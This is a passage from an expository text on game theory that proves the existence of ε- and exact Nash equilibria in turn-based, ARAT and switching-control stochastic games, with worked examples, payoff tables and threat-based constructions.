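If nobody deviates, every player then receives at least their value at the start of the game minus ε/2. A deviator receives at most their value at the history where they deviate plus ε/2. The second value may be much higher than the first, so these bounds do not guarantee that a deviator gains at most ε.

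The following game shows what can go wrong. Player 2 first chooses Stop or Pass. After Pass, player 1 chooses Decline or Accept. No later move affects the payoffs.

| Play | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Pass, Decline | 0 | 1 |
| Pass, Accept | 1 | 1 |

Player 1's value at the start is 0, because an opponent trying to minimize player 1's payoff would choose Stop. Declining guarantees player 1 this value, so it is an optimal strategy from the start. Player 2's only optimal strategy is to pass. If both use these strategies, player 1 gets 0 but could get 1 by accepting, and player 2 could not then reduce this payoff. The strategies are therefore not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

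When player 2 passed, which was in player 2's own interest, player 1's value rose from 0 to 1, but declining still guaranteed player 1 only the old value. To avoid this, each player needs a strategy that is near-optimal after every history, not just from the start, which in this game means that player 1 must accept.

### How rounding completes the argument

Le Roux and Pauly (2014) give a complete proof in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, where they obtain the required strategies by rounding the payoffs. They credit Mertens and Neyman with the case of finitely many players and bounded payoffs.

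Rounding every payoff down to a multiple of ε leaves only finitely many payoff levels, because the original payoffs are bounded. If ε = 0.1, for example, a payoff of 0.67 becomes 0.6. After each history h, there is therefore a highest level vᵢ(h) that player i has a strategy to guarantee. Player i cannot guarantee the next level up, so by Martin's theorem the other players can hold player i to vᵢ(h), which is therefore the value of the rounded game after h.

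So far, player i has a separate optimal strategy for each history from which play might continue. To combine these into one strategy, player i checks after every move whether the strategy in use still guarantees the value at the current history. If it does, player i keeps it. Otherwise, player i switches to a strategy that is optimal from that history.

Suppose player i follows this rule from some history h onwards. The strategy in use at h guarantees vᵢ(h), and it continues to do so while player i follows it. Player i switches only when the value has risen above the guaranteed level, so every switch raises the guarantee by at least one level. There are finitely many levels, so player i switches finitely often. After the last switch, player i follows one strategy for the rest of the game and receives at least its guarantee, which is at least vᵢ(h). The combined strategy is therefore subgame-optimal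 in the rounded game.

Now let every player follow such a strategy, and let p be the play that results. If player i is the first to leave p, the others switch to a strategy that holds player i to their value from then on. They can tell who deviated because only one player moves at a time. Suppose that player i deviates at a history h on p, and that h′ is the history immediately after the deviation. In the rounded game,

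player i's payoff after deviating ≤ vᵢ(h′) ≤ vᵢ(h) ≤ player i's payoff from p.

The first inequality holds because the others punish player i. The second holds because it was player i's turn at h, so player i could have moved to h′ and guaranteed vᵢ(h′) from there. The third holds because player i's original strategy is optimal after every history, including h. The third inequality fails in the game with Pass and Accept if player 1 plans to decline.

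No player can therefore gain by deviating in the rounded game. Each original payoff exceeds the rounded one by less than ε, so a deviation in the original game gains less than ε, and the strategies form a pure ε-equilibrium. The punishers may hurt themselves by carrying out their threats, and this objection led to later work on credible punishments.

The two-state example from the first section illustrates the construction. It has no chance moves, and each player has an exactly optimal strategy after every history, so rounding is unnecessary. Player 1's optimal strategy is always to cross, and player 2's is always to stay. When player 1 crosses, player 2's value rises from 0 to 1, and player 2 gets 1 by staying. Adding player 1's threat to wait forever produces the equilibrium with memory described earlier.

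Le Roux and Pauly's version also covers countably many players and payoffs that have an upper bound but no lower bound, provided the players have finitely many choices at each stage. The switching rule depends on the upper bound, which prevents a player's guaranteed level from rising infinitely often.

### Why ε is necessary

Even a one-player game may have no exact equilibrium. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (De Pril, Flesch and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the player decides at every stage whether to stop. Stopping at stage n gives a payoff of 1 − 1/n, and never stopping gives 0.

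The player can get a payoff as close to 1 as they like, but whatever stage they stop at, stopping one stage later would give a higher payoff. Never stopping gives a lower payoff than stopping at any stage after the first. No strategy is optimal, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Stopping at any stage n ≥ 1/ε is an ε-equilibrium, because it gives a payoff of at least 1 − ε and every strategy gives less than 1.

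The example also shows why the switching rule needs finitely many levels. Without rounding, the player could plan to stop at stage 10, change the plan at stage 9 to stopping at stage 100, change it again at stage 99, and so on. Each new plan is better than the last, but the player never carries any of them out and receives 0. If we round payoffs down to multiples of 0.1, the highest level is 0.9. Any plan to stop at stage 10 or later reaches this level, so the player has no reason to change it.

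If the payoffs take only finitely many values, the argument gives an exact equilibrium without rounding. This covers games in which each of several players wins or loses and their winning sets may overlap. De Pril and colleagues prove that such games even have a secure equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which no player can switch to another best reply that makes some opponent worse off and no opponent better off.

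Exact equilibria can also exist when there are infinitely many payoff levels. Le Roux and Pauly show that, with finitely many choices at each stage, upper semi-continuous payoffs are enough. Under this condition, if the plays in a sequence agree with a limit play for longer and longer and their payoffs converge, the limit play's payoff is at least the limit of theirs. The stopping game violates the condition because plays that stop later and later approach the play that never stops, and their payoffs approach 1, but the play that never stops has payoff 0.

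Le Roux and Pauly also identify the pattern behind such failures. A player can leave some play at later and later stages, each departure gives that player a higher payoff than the one before, and never leaving gives a lower payoff than the later departures. In a game with Borel payoffs, this pattern occurs exactly when choices can be removed to leave a game with finitely many choices at each stage and no Nash equilibrium.

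### Adding chance moves

The derivation of the value from Martin's 1975 theorem fails when the game includes chance moves. If a fair coin decides who wins, neither player has a strategy that guarantees a win, but the game has value 1/2. *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (2009) points out that such games require Martin's 1998 theorem, which also covers simultaneous moves. According to *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (Hansen and Raskin, 2019), an observation by Maitra and Sudderth extends that theorem to games with random transitions.

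Rounding is no longer enough either. De Pril and colleagues note that expected payoffs may take infinitely many values even when the payoffs take only a few. A player's value could then rise infinitely often, and the switching rule might keep changing the strategy forever.

*Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2022) supplies the missing step by a different method. It shows that for every ε > 0, each player in a stochastic game with bounded Borel payoffs has a strategy that guarantees, after every history, an expected payoff of at least the player's maxmin at that history minus ε. In the one-against-all games of a turn-based game, the maxmin is the value. The proof selects an action after each history by solving a one-stage game, and a player who moves alone at that stage does not need to randomise.

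The threat argument then works with expected payoffs. Each player uses a pure strategy that is ε/2-optimal after every history. If player i deviates at h, the others can hold player i's expected payoff to at most vᵢ(h) + ε/2. Continuing would have given player i an expected payoff of at least vᵢ(h) − ε/2, so deviating gains at most ε. The players observe the actions and the outcomes of chance, so they can always tell a deviation from a chance outcome.

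Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński (2004), in *On Nash equilibria in stochastic games*, had already proved that pure ε-equilibria exist in turn-based games with chance on a finite graph when each player wants the play to belong to a given Borel set. They also found that exact equilibria may not exist, even though each player either wins or loses.

A variant of the stopping game shows how this can happen. A player waits for n stages and then stops, after which a fair coin is tossed for ever. The player wins if at least one of the first n tosses is heads. The probability of winning is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so waiting one more stage is always better, but a player who never stops loses. The only payoffs are 0 and 1, which would guarantee an exact equilibrium in a game without chance moves.

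Games with chance moves have exact equilibria under stronger conditions. De Pril and colleagues prove that exact equilibria exist if there are countably many states, finitely many actions in each state, and bounded payoffs that vary continuously with the play. Finite games with discounted payoffs satisfy these conditions, but limiting averages are not continuous, because they depend entirely on what happens in the long run. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that exact equilibria also exist if the players' goals are ω-regular, which means that a finite automaton reading the infinite play can determine who has won. The goal in the coin-tossing game is not ω-regular, because a finite automaton cannot keep track of an arbitrarily long wait.

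## The 1997 theorem for turn-based and additive games

In a finite turn-based game with average payoffs, every one-against-all game has pure stationary strategies that are exactly optimal, even if transitions involve chance. Thuijsman and Raghavan added threats of punishment to these strategies to prove that every finite turn-based stochastic game with limiting average payoffs has a pure Nash equilibrium (Theorem 1). The theorem holds for any number of players, and the same strategies form an equilibrium from every initial state. Theorem 2 extends the result to ARAT games, in which the players move simultaneously.

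### A game without a stationary equilibrium

The players need some memory, because a turn-based game may have no equilibrium in stationary strategies. Thuijsman shows this with the following two-player game.

| State | Who chooses | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Top | The game ends with payoffs 2 and 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Bottom | With probability 1/2 the game ends with payoffs 3 and −1; otherwise it moves to state 2 |
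| 2 | Player 2 | Left | The game moves to state 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Right | The game stays in state 2 |

When the game "ends", it moves to a state where nobody has a choice and the players receive the stated payoffs at every later stage. Payoffs in states 1 and 2 are 0, so if the game never ends, each player's average payoff is 0.

Suppose that player 1 chooses Top with probability x and player 2 chooses Left with probability y whenever they have the move. If y is positive, however small, the game always returns from state 2 to state 1 eventually. Each visit to state 1 leads to the ending (2, 1) with probability x and to the ending (3, −1) with probability (1 − x)/2. The overall probabilities of the two endings are therefore 2x/(1 + x) and (1 − x)/(1 + x), and from either state the average payoffs are

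(3 + x)/(1 + x) for player 1 and (3x − 1)/(1 + x) for player 2.

Player 1 does best with x = 0, which gives 3. To come within ε of this, player 1 must choose Top with probability at most ε/(2 − ε), and then player 2 gets at most 2ε − 1. But player 2 can get 0 from state 2 by always choosing Right, and so gains more than ε if ε is below 1/3.

If y = 0, the game never leaves state 2. Top then gives player 1 a payoff of 2, and Bottom gives 3/2 on average. To come within ε of 2, player 1 must choose Bottom with probability at most 2ε. Player 2 can then raise their payoff from state 2 from 0 to at least (1 − 3ε)/(1 − ε) by always choosing Left. This gain exceeds ε if ε is below 2 − √3, or about 0.27. For such ε, the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium.

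The argument requires the same strategies to work from both states. If the game always starts in state 1, Top and Right form an equilibrium, because the game ends before player 2 moves. If it always starts in state 2, Bottom and Right form an equilibrium, because player 1 never moves.

With discounted payoffs, the game has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. For β near 1, player 1 chooses Top with probability 1/3 and player 2 chooses Left with probability (1 − β)/(β(2β − 1)), which is about 0.01 when β = 0.99. As β tends to 1, the probability of Left tends to 0. But if player 2 never chooses Left, player 1 should always choose Top, so the limit strategies are not an equilibrium for average payoffs.

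### Constructing the equilibrium

Let vᵢ(s) be the value of player i's one-against-all game from state s. By Liggett and Lippman's theorem,

- player i has a pure stationary strategy fᵢ that guarantees at least vᵢ(s) from every state s;
- the other players have a pure stationary strategy gᵢ that holds player i to at most vᵢ(s) from every state s.

The strategy gᵢ specifies one action for each state where an opponent of player i moves, so the opponents can each carry out their own part without coordination.

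In the equilibrium, every player i begins by following fᵢ. If player i is the first to choose an action that fᵢ does not prescribe, all the others switch permanently to gᵢ from the next stage. Each player only has to remember who deviated first, if anyone has. An automaton with n + 1 memory states can do this, and Thuijsman and Raghavan call such strategies "almost stationary".

For the two-state game above, the solutions of the one-against-all games are as follows.

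| Game | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Player's optimal action | Opponent's punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's | 2 | 0 | Top | Right |
| Player 2's | −1/2 | 0 | Right | Bottom |

In player 1's game, player 2 stays in state 2 forever, so Bottom is worth only 3/2 and player 1 prefers Top. In player 2's game, player 1 chooses Bottom. From state 1, player 2 then gets −1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise reaches state 2 and gets 0 by staying there.

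In this construction, player 1 therefore chooses Top and player 2 chooses Right. If the game starts in state 1, the payoffs are 2 and 1. If it starts in state 2, both players get 0. Player 2 would gain by choosing Left if player 1 then chose Top, but player 1 threatens to respond with Bottom.

### Why nobody gains by deviating

Thuijsman and Raghavan leave the final step of the proof to the reader with the words "It can be verified". *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2011) gives a detailed check for turn-based games with chance in which every player either wins or loses. The check splits the deviator's payoff at the first deviation, and the same approach works for average payoffs.

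Let wᵢ(s) be player i's payoff from state s if every player follows the agreed plan f₁, …, fₙ. Since fᵢ guarantees vᵢ(s) whatever the others do,

wᵢ(s) ≥ vᵢ(s) for every state s.

We also need to know that player i cannot raise the expected value of their own game by choosing an action. If player i moves in state s, then for every action a,

Σₜ p(t | s, a) vᵢ(t) ≤ vᵢ(s).

To see this, suppose player i chooses a once and then follows fᵢ. The strategy fᵢ guarantees vᵢ(t) from the next state t, and the payoff at the first stage does not affect the average. Player i can therefore guarantee the left-hand side from state s. By definition, player i cannot guarantee more than the value, so the left-hand side is at most vᵢ(s).

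Suppose player i uses another strategy σ while the others keep their equilibrium strategies. We may assume σ is pure, because randomising during the game is equivalent to choosing a pure strategy at random beforehand, and an average of payoffs cannot exceed all of them.

Let D be the set of finite histories at which σ departs from fᵢ for the first time. Until then, all players choose the same actions as they would if player i followed fᵢ. Each history h in D therefore has the same probability q(h) under both strategies. Plays on which player i never deviates also have the same probabilities and payoffs, so they cancel out, and

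payoff from σ − payoff from fᵢ = Σ q(h) [U(h) − wᵢ(s)].

The sum runs over all h in D, s is the state at the end of h, and U(h) is player i's expected payoff from σ once h has occurred. If player i had followed fᵢ instead, the expected payoff after h would be wᵢ(s), because the plan is stationary and the earlier payoffs do not matter.

Suppose that σ chooses action a after h. The game moves to state t with probability p(t | s, a), and the others follow gᵢ from then on. This holds player i to at most vᵢ(t), whatever σ does next. Therefore

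U(h) ≤ Σₜ p(t | s, a) vᵢ(t) ≤ vᵢ(s) ≤ wᵢ(s).

No term in the sum is positive, so player i does not gain by using σ. The argument applies to every player and every initial state, which proves Theorem 1.

A player who deviates may still get lucky. If player 1 chooses Bottom in the example, they have an even chance of getting 3, which is more than the 2 they get from Top. But if the game moves to state 2 instead, player 2 stays there and player 1 gets 0. Bottom therefore gives player 1 an average of 3/2, which is less than the 2 from Top.

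### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that all players observe each other's actions. If they saw only the states, player i could sometimes switch to an action that led to the same states with different probabilities, and no single transition would reveal the switch. The proof also relies on the plan being pure. If player i were supposed to choose by tossing a coin, the others could not tell from one action whether player i had done so. This difficulty arises in Thuijsman and Raghavan's Theorem 3, on two-player switching-control games, where player 1 may have to randomise and player 2 tests player 1's choices statistically.

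Every one-against-all game must also have a value, because vᵢ in the chain of inequalities above is both the amount to which the others can hold player i and the amount that fᵢ guarantees. If player i could guarantee only 1/2 and the others could hold player i only to 3/4, then player i might receive 1/2 from the plan and gain up to 1/4 by deviating. Such gaps can occur in games with simultaneous moves and at least three players.

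The strategies have to be optimal from every state. Player i might deviate in any state that the plan reaches, so fᵢ must still guarantee the value there, and gᵢ must work from any state the deviation might lead to. If the strategies are only ε/2-optimal from every state, the punished payoff may be ε/2 too high and the payoff from the plan ε/2 too low, so the players have an ε-equilibrium if the other conditions hold.

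Finally, the proof uses the fact that average payoffs ignore the past. This makes the value depend only on the current state and prevents a deviator from gaining by a single high payoff. Discounted payoffs do not have this property, but the proof needs only a small change, because past payoffs merely add a fixed amount to the total and rescale what follows. The inequality for player i's actions becomes

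(1 − β) rᵢ(s, a) + β Σₜ p(t | s, a) vᵢ(t) ≤ vᵢ(s),

and the rest of the argument is the same. Payoffs that depend on the past in a more complicated way may require strategies that are optimal after every history, as in Mertens and Neyman's argument.

### Comparison with Mertens and Neyman's argument

Mertens and Neyman's argument applies to far more payoff functions than the 1997 theorem and does not require finitely many states. But the 1997 theorem is stronger for the finite games it covers. It allows chance moves, and its equilibrium is exact because Liggett and Lippman's strategies are exactly optimal, so there is no need to round the payoffs. The players also follow simple rules, whereas the strategies in the earlier argument could depend on the whole history.

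Thuijsman and Raghavan do not mention the earlier argument, and write that equilibria were not previously known to exist in turn-based games with average payoffs. However, in *Subgame-perfection in recursive perfect information games, where each player controls one state*, Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues (2014) point out that Mertens and Neyman's result already gave ε-equilibria for games without chance moves, and credit Thuijsman and Raghavan with reducing ε to 0.

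Neither argument ensures that players would want to carry out their threats. In the example, once player 2 has chosen Left, player 1 can get 2 immediately by choosing Top. If player 1 punishes player 2 by choosing Bottom and player 2 then stays in state 2, player 1 gets only 3/2 on average.

### Computing the equilibrium

To compute the equilibrium, one solves n zero-sum games and combines the solutions. Finite algorithms for this existed before 1997. Raghavan, Tijs and Vrieze, in *On Stochastic Games with Additive Reward and Transition Structure*, the paper that introduced ARAT games in 1985, show that a method of Hoffman and Karp works for discounted payoffs:

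1. Begin with a guess for the value of every state that is not too high, such as the lowest payoff in the game.
2. In each state, find player 1's best action on the assumption that the guesses are the true values of the next states.
3. Fix these actions and find player 2's best reply. This is a Markov decision process, which linear programming can solve.
4. Use player 1's resulting payoffs as the new guesses and return to step 2, unless they are the same as before.

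The guesses never fall, and at least one rises in every round until player 1's strategy is optimal. Player 1 has only finitely many pure stationary strategies, so the procedure stops.

In player 1's game from the example, the lowest payoff is 0. If all the guesses are 0, Top and Bottom look equally good. Suppose we try Bottom. Player 2's best reply is Right, and player 1 gets 3β/2 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. With the new guesses, Top is worth 2β and Bottom is still worth 3β/2, so player 1 switches to Top. Player 2's best reply is again Right, and another round changes nothing.

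If β is above Gurvich and Miltersen's threshold, the strategies this method finds for a turn-based game are also optimal for average payoffs. Other methods work with average payoffs directly. Raghavan and colleagues adapt an algorithm for switching-control games. *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) proposes a method in which the players respond to each other with strategies that are optimal for all discount factors near 1.

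### Simultaneous moves with additive effects

With n players, the two conditions that define an ARAT game become

rᵢ(s, a) = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(s, aⱼ),

p(t | s, a) = Σⱼ pⱼ(t | s, aⱼ).

The earlier pricing game between two firms has this form. Each firm receives 2 if its rival charges the high price, plus 1 if it charges the low price itself. There is only one state, so the condition on transitions holds automatically.

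Theorem 2 states that every finite ARAT game with average payoffs has a pure Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies are the same as before. When we merge player i's opponents into one player, their contributions add up, so each one-against-all game is a two-player zero-sum ARAT game. By the 1985 theorem, both sides have pure stationary optimal strategies, which we again call fᵢ and gᵢ.

The proof of Theorem 1 needs one change, because the other players now act at the same stage as the deviator. They follow the plan at that stage and can start to punish only at the next one. Their planned actions may be much better for player i than punishment would be, so the expected value of the next state can exceed vᵢ(s). We therefore have to compare player i's payoff from deviating directly with what player i would receive from the plan.

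Fix a state s. For each action a of player i, let

A(a) = Σₜ pᵢ(t | s, a) vᵢ(t)

be player i's contribution to the expected value of the next state. Let B(b) be the corresponding contribution of the others when they choose the joint action b, and let b\* be the joint action that makes B as small as possible.

If player i chooses a once and then follows fᵢ, player i guarantees at least A(a) + B(b\*). Hence vᵢ(s) ≥ A(a) + B(b\*) for every a. On the other hand, suppose that player i follows fᵢ while the others choose b\* and then follow gᵢ. Player i receives at most A(fᵢ(s)) + B(b\*), and since fᵢ is optimal, this must be at least vᵢ(s). Combining the two inequalities gives

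A(a) ≤ A(fᵢ(s)) for every action a.

The action that the plan prescribes therefore makes player i's own contribution as large as possible, whatever the others do at that stage.

Now let b be the joint action that the plan prescribes for the others in state s. If player i deviates to a, the expected payoff is at most A(a) + B(b), because the others hold player i to the value of the next state. This is at most A(fᵢ(s)) + B(b), the expected value of the next state if player i follows the plan. In every state, the plan gives player i at least their value, so

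A(a) + B(b) ≤ A(fᵢ(s)) + B(b) ≤ wᵢ(s).

We can then split the deviator's payoff at the first deviation exactly as before. This proves Theorem 2.

This part of the proof uses only the additivity of the transitions. The payoffs must also be additive so that the 1985 theorem provides pure optimal strategies. *Stochastic games with additive transitions* later proved that exact equilibria exist even when the payoffs are not additive, though the strategies may depend on the history. It also showed that two-player zero-sum games with additive transitions always have stationary optimal strategies for average payoffs, which Raghavan and colleagues had suspected in 1985 but could not prove.

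The equilibrium in Theorem 2 is pure because the players can remember deviations. In an example from 1985, players have choices in only one state. When β = 1/2, their pure stationary strategies give these discounted payoffs, rounded to two decimal places.

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: first action | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.33, 1.27 |
| Player 1: second action | 0.86, −3.14 | 2.38, −3.15 |

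If both players choose their first action, player 2 prefers to switch to the second. Player 1 then prefers their own second action, player 2 then returns to the first, and player 1 then does the same, so no pair of pure stationary strategies is an equilibrium. Raghavan and colleagues note that such examples also exist for average payoffs.

### The ordered field property

An ordered field is a system of numbers in which we can compare, add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). Examples are the rational numbers and the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Here, a class of games has the ordered field property if, whenever a game's payoffs and transition probabilities all belong to an ordered field, the game has an equilibrium whose strategy probabilities and payoffs belong to the same field.

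Thuijsman and Raghavan's Theorem 4 states that turn-based games, ARAT games and two-player switching-control games have this property for average payoffs. The proof is short for turn-based and ARAT games, where the equilibrium strategies are pure and so use only the probabilities 0 and 1. If nobody deviates, the players follow pure stationary strategies, and the game becomes a Markov chain. Its long-run frequencies, and the probabilities of ending up in different parts of it, solve linear equations whose coefficients come from the transition probabilities. Solving linear equations takes only the four arithmetic operations, so if the game is rational, the equilibrium payoffs are rational too. An algorithm can therefore write down the equilibrium exactly.

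Additive transitions alone are not enough for this. Raghavan and colleagues give a zero-sum game with two states in which each player has two actions. At every stage a fair coin decides whose action determines the next state. The first action leads to state 1 and the second to state 2. Player 1's payoffs are not additive:

| State | Player 1's action | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
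|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | Second | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | First | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Second | −1 | 1 |

The value for average payoffs is 12√30 − 66, or about −0.27, which is irrational although every number in the game is rational.

The 1985 paper also reports that the ordered field property fails for ARAT games that are not zero-sum. This does not contradict Theorem 4, because the paper considers stationary equilibria, whereas the players in the 1997 construction remember who has deviated.

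### Better and worse equilibria

Theorem 1 guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the one it constructs may be bad for everyone. In the pricing game, each firm's optimal strategy in its own one-against-all game is to charge the low price. The construction therefore makes both firms charge the low price forever and earn 1, although they earn 2 in the equilibrium described earlier. It misses this better outcome because each player's strategy is designed for opponents who want to hurt them, not opponents who pursue their own interests.

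The same thing happens in the two-state game. If it starts in state 2, the construction gives both players 0. Thuijsman's survey modifies the construction for two players and finds a better equilibrium:

- player 1 always follows f₁, their optimal strategy from their own game;
- player 2 plays a best reply to f₁, but switches to punishing player 1 for ever if player 1 deviates.

Player 2 is already playing a best reply, so player 1 doesn't need to threaten them. Player 1 receives at least their value from every state, so player 2's threat deters them from deviating, as in the proof of Theorem 1.

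In the example, player 1 always chooses Top. Player 2's best reply is Left, which gives payoffs of 2 and 1 from both states. If player 1 ever chooses Bottom and the game reaches state 2, player 2 stays there forever, so deviating gives player 1 only 3/2. Without this threat, player 1 could choose Bottom at every opportunity and eventually get 3.

The result depends on which player follows the strategy from their own game. If we reverse the roles, player 2 always chooses Right, player 1's best reply is Top, and both players again get 0 from state 2.

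Threats can also support other plans. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* shows that a pure plan can be part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it gives every player at least their value after every history that can occur under the plan. The result covers finite turn-based games in which each player wins or loses and the payoffs do not depend on any finite initial part of the play, but the same proof works for average payoffs.

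This condition lets us find an equilibrium that is even better for player 1. Play starts in state 2, where player 2 chooses Left, and player 1 then chooses Bottom. If the game does not end, player 2 chooses Left again, and this time player 1 chooses Top. Player 1 gets 3 or 2 with equal probability, and player 2 gets −1 or 1. Player 2's expected payoff is therefore 0, which equals their value from state 2. Player 2 cannot gain by staying in state 2 at the start, and player 1 cannot gain by choosing Bottom a second time if player 2 would respond by staying in state 2 for ever.

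| Plan from state 2 | Player 1's expected payoff | Player 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 always chooses Right | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then Top | 2 | 1 |
| Left, then Bottom; if the game returns to state 2, Left, then Top | 5/2 | 0 |

All three plans are equilibria when the players add the appropriate threats. Both players prefer the second plan to the first, but player 1's favorite is the third plan and player 2's is the second. Theorem 1 does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach, or even whether they will avoid the one in which both get nothing.

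## Simultaneous moves: what the 1997 method still needs

The 1997 construction requires that each punisher can carry out their own part of a punishment and that everyone notices a deviation at once. ARAT games meet both requirements because the strategies involved are pure. In other games with simultaneous moves, players may have to randomise. Several punishers may then need to coordinate their random choices, and a player who is supposed to randomise can instead choose the more profitable action. Nobody can detect this deviation from a single move.

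### Punishers who need a shared coin

Thuijsman and Raghavan illustrate the coordination problem with a three-player game that has only one state. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 Left or Right, and player 3 Near or Far. Player 1 has a maxmin of 1/2 and a minmax of 3/4 when their payoffs are as follows.

| | Left, Near | Left, Far | Right, Near | Right, Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
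| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 chooses Top with probability x. If the others know x, they can choose Left and Near, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 − x, or Right and Far, which gives x. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at most 1/2, and tossing a fair coin achieves this.

Now suppose player 2 chooses Left with probability y and player 3 independently chooses Near with probability z. Top gives player 1 a payoff of 1 − yz, and Bottom gives 1 − (1 − y)(1 − z). To hold player 1 below 3/4, the others would need both yz and (1 − y)(1 − z) to exceed 1/4. But their product is y(1 − y) · z(1 − z), which is at most 1/16, so they cannot both exceed 1/4. If players 2 and 3 each choose by tossing a fair coin, player 1 gets exactly 3/4 from either action.

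Players 2 and 3 could do better if they both saw a coin toss that player 1 did not. They would choose Left and Near after heads, and Right and Far after tails. Player 1 would then get 1/2 from either action. The merged opponent in the one-against-all game can correlate its choices this way, so the value of that game is 1/2. Even if the game is repeated forever, separate players cannot do this without such a coin, because player 1 sees all the past actions they might use to create a shared secret.

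The proof of Theorem 1 requires player 1's guarantee to equal the punishment level, but here the guarantee is 1/2 and the punishment level is 3/4. Suppose player 2 receives 1 for Left and 0 for Right, and player 3 receives 1 for Near and 0 for Far. In the construction, player 1 tosses a coin and the others choose Left and Near, so player 1 averages 1/2. The threat of punishment does not deter player 1 from always choosing Bottom instead, which yields 1 until the others react and 3/4 afterwards.

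The game still has an equilibrium, since Bottom, Left and Near give every player 1. The example shows only that zero-sum strategies and threats do not always produce one. Any game with one state is a switching-control game, so the method cannot cover all three-player switching-control games.

### Why turn-based and additive games escape

In turn-based and ARAT games, every punisher follows a pure stationary strategy, so the punishers do not need a shared coin.

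Thuijsman, Flesch and Vrieze (2009), in *n-Player Stochastic Games with Additive Transitions*, give a three-player example in which everyone moves at once. All players earn 0 until the game ends. At each stage, each player chooses Stay or Exit, and chance then selects one of the three players with equal probability. If the selected player chose Stay, the game continues; otherwise it ends, with the following payoffs at every later stage.

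| Player whose Exit takes effect | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

To punish player 1, player 2 exits and player 3 stays. Player 1's best reply is to exit, which gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, so player 1's value is 1/2. The same holds for the other players, with the roles rotated. In the 1997 construction, everyone therefore exits at the first stage, and each player's expected payoff is 4/3.

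If player 1 stays instead, the game ends with a payoff to player 1 of 0 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 1/3. Otherwise it continues, and the punishment holds player 1 to at most 1/2. Staying therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of at most 7/6, less than 4/3. Without the punishment, player 1 could stay at every stage and expect 3/2. Thuijsman and colleagues report that the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε, so some dependence on the past is necessary.

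### Two-player switching-control games

With only two players, there is a single punisher, so no coordination problem arises. By Thuijsman and Raghavan's Theorem 3, every two-player switching-control game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Filar's theorem gives both players stationary optimal strategies in each one-against-all game, but these strategies may randomise.

The construction starts with a stationary strategy x that is optimal for player 1 in player 1's own game. Player 2 plays g, a pure stationary best reply to x. Player 1 receives at least v₁, because x guarantees it. Player 2 receives at least v₂, because a best reply does at least as well against x as player 2's own optimal strategy.

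Player 2's actions are pure, so player 1 notices any deviation immediately, but player 1's actions may be random, and player 2 can check them only by observing many choices in the same state. This is possible in recurrent states, to which play keeps returning, but not in transient states, which play eventually leaves and never revisits. Suppose player 1 is supposed to toss a coin once to decide whether the game ends with a payoff to player 1 of 0 or 2. Player 1 would choose 2 without tossing the coin, and player 2 could not prove that player 1 had skipped the toss.

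Thuijsman and Raghavan therefore replace x in every transient state with one of the actions that x uses there with positive probability. They choose the replacement that is best for player 2 among those under which play still reaches the recurrent states with probability 1. Some pure replacement gives player 2 at least as much as the original mixture, so the best one does too.

The replacement also leaves player 1 with at least v₁. There are two kinds of transient state to check:

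- If player 1 controls the transition, no action can raise the expected value of player 1's game. Since x is optimal, it cannot lower that value on average, so every action that x uses must leave it unchanged.
- If player 2 controls the transition, player 1's action does not affect the next state, and no action of player 2 can lower the expected value of player 1's game.

The expected value of player 1's game therefore does not fall before play reaches the recurrent states. The players then follow x and g as before, and player 1 receives at least v₁. Payoffs in the transient states do not affect the average.

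Switching control also makes the punishments effective. A deviating player who controls the transition cannot move the game to states with a higher expected value. A deviating player who does not control it cannot change where the game goes next, and the plan already gives that player at least their value there. In both cases, a player who is caught and punished does no better than under the plan.

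### Testing whether a player really randomises

Player 1 can still cheat in a recurrent state by choosing among the permitted actions with the wrong probabilities. The following one-state game shows why this matters. The entries are the payoffs to player 1 and player 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Player 1's optimal strategy in their own game is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees 1/2. Player 2's best reply is Left, which gives player 2 an average of 3/2. But player 1 would then gain by always choosing Top, for a payoff of 1, leaving player 2 with nothing. If player 2 detects this, they can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin too.

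To detect such deviations, player 2 counts how often player 1 chooses each action. Vrieze and Thuijsman used this kind of test in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States* (1989), and Thuijsman's 1992 monograph applies it to games with several recurrent states. By the law of large numbers, for any tolerance α and error probability δ there is a stage N such that, if player 1 follows the plan, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed frequencies stay within α of the planned probabilities at every stage from N onwards. If the frequencies leave this range at stage N or later, player 2 punishes player 1 from then on.

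In the example, let α and δ both be 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent trials is far from its mean, shows that N = 70,000 is enough. Player 1 can cheat without punishment before stage 70,000, but this does not affect the limiting average. If player 1 always chooses Top, player 2 begins the punishment at that stage. If player 1 avoids punishment, the frequency of Top never exceeds 0.51 after that stage, and neither does player 1's average payoff.

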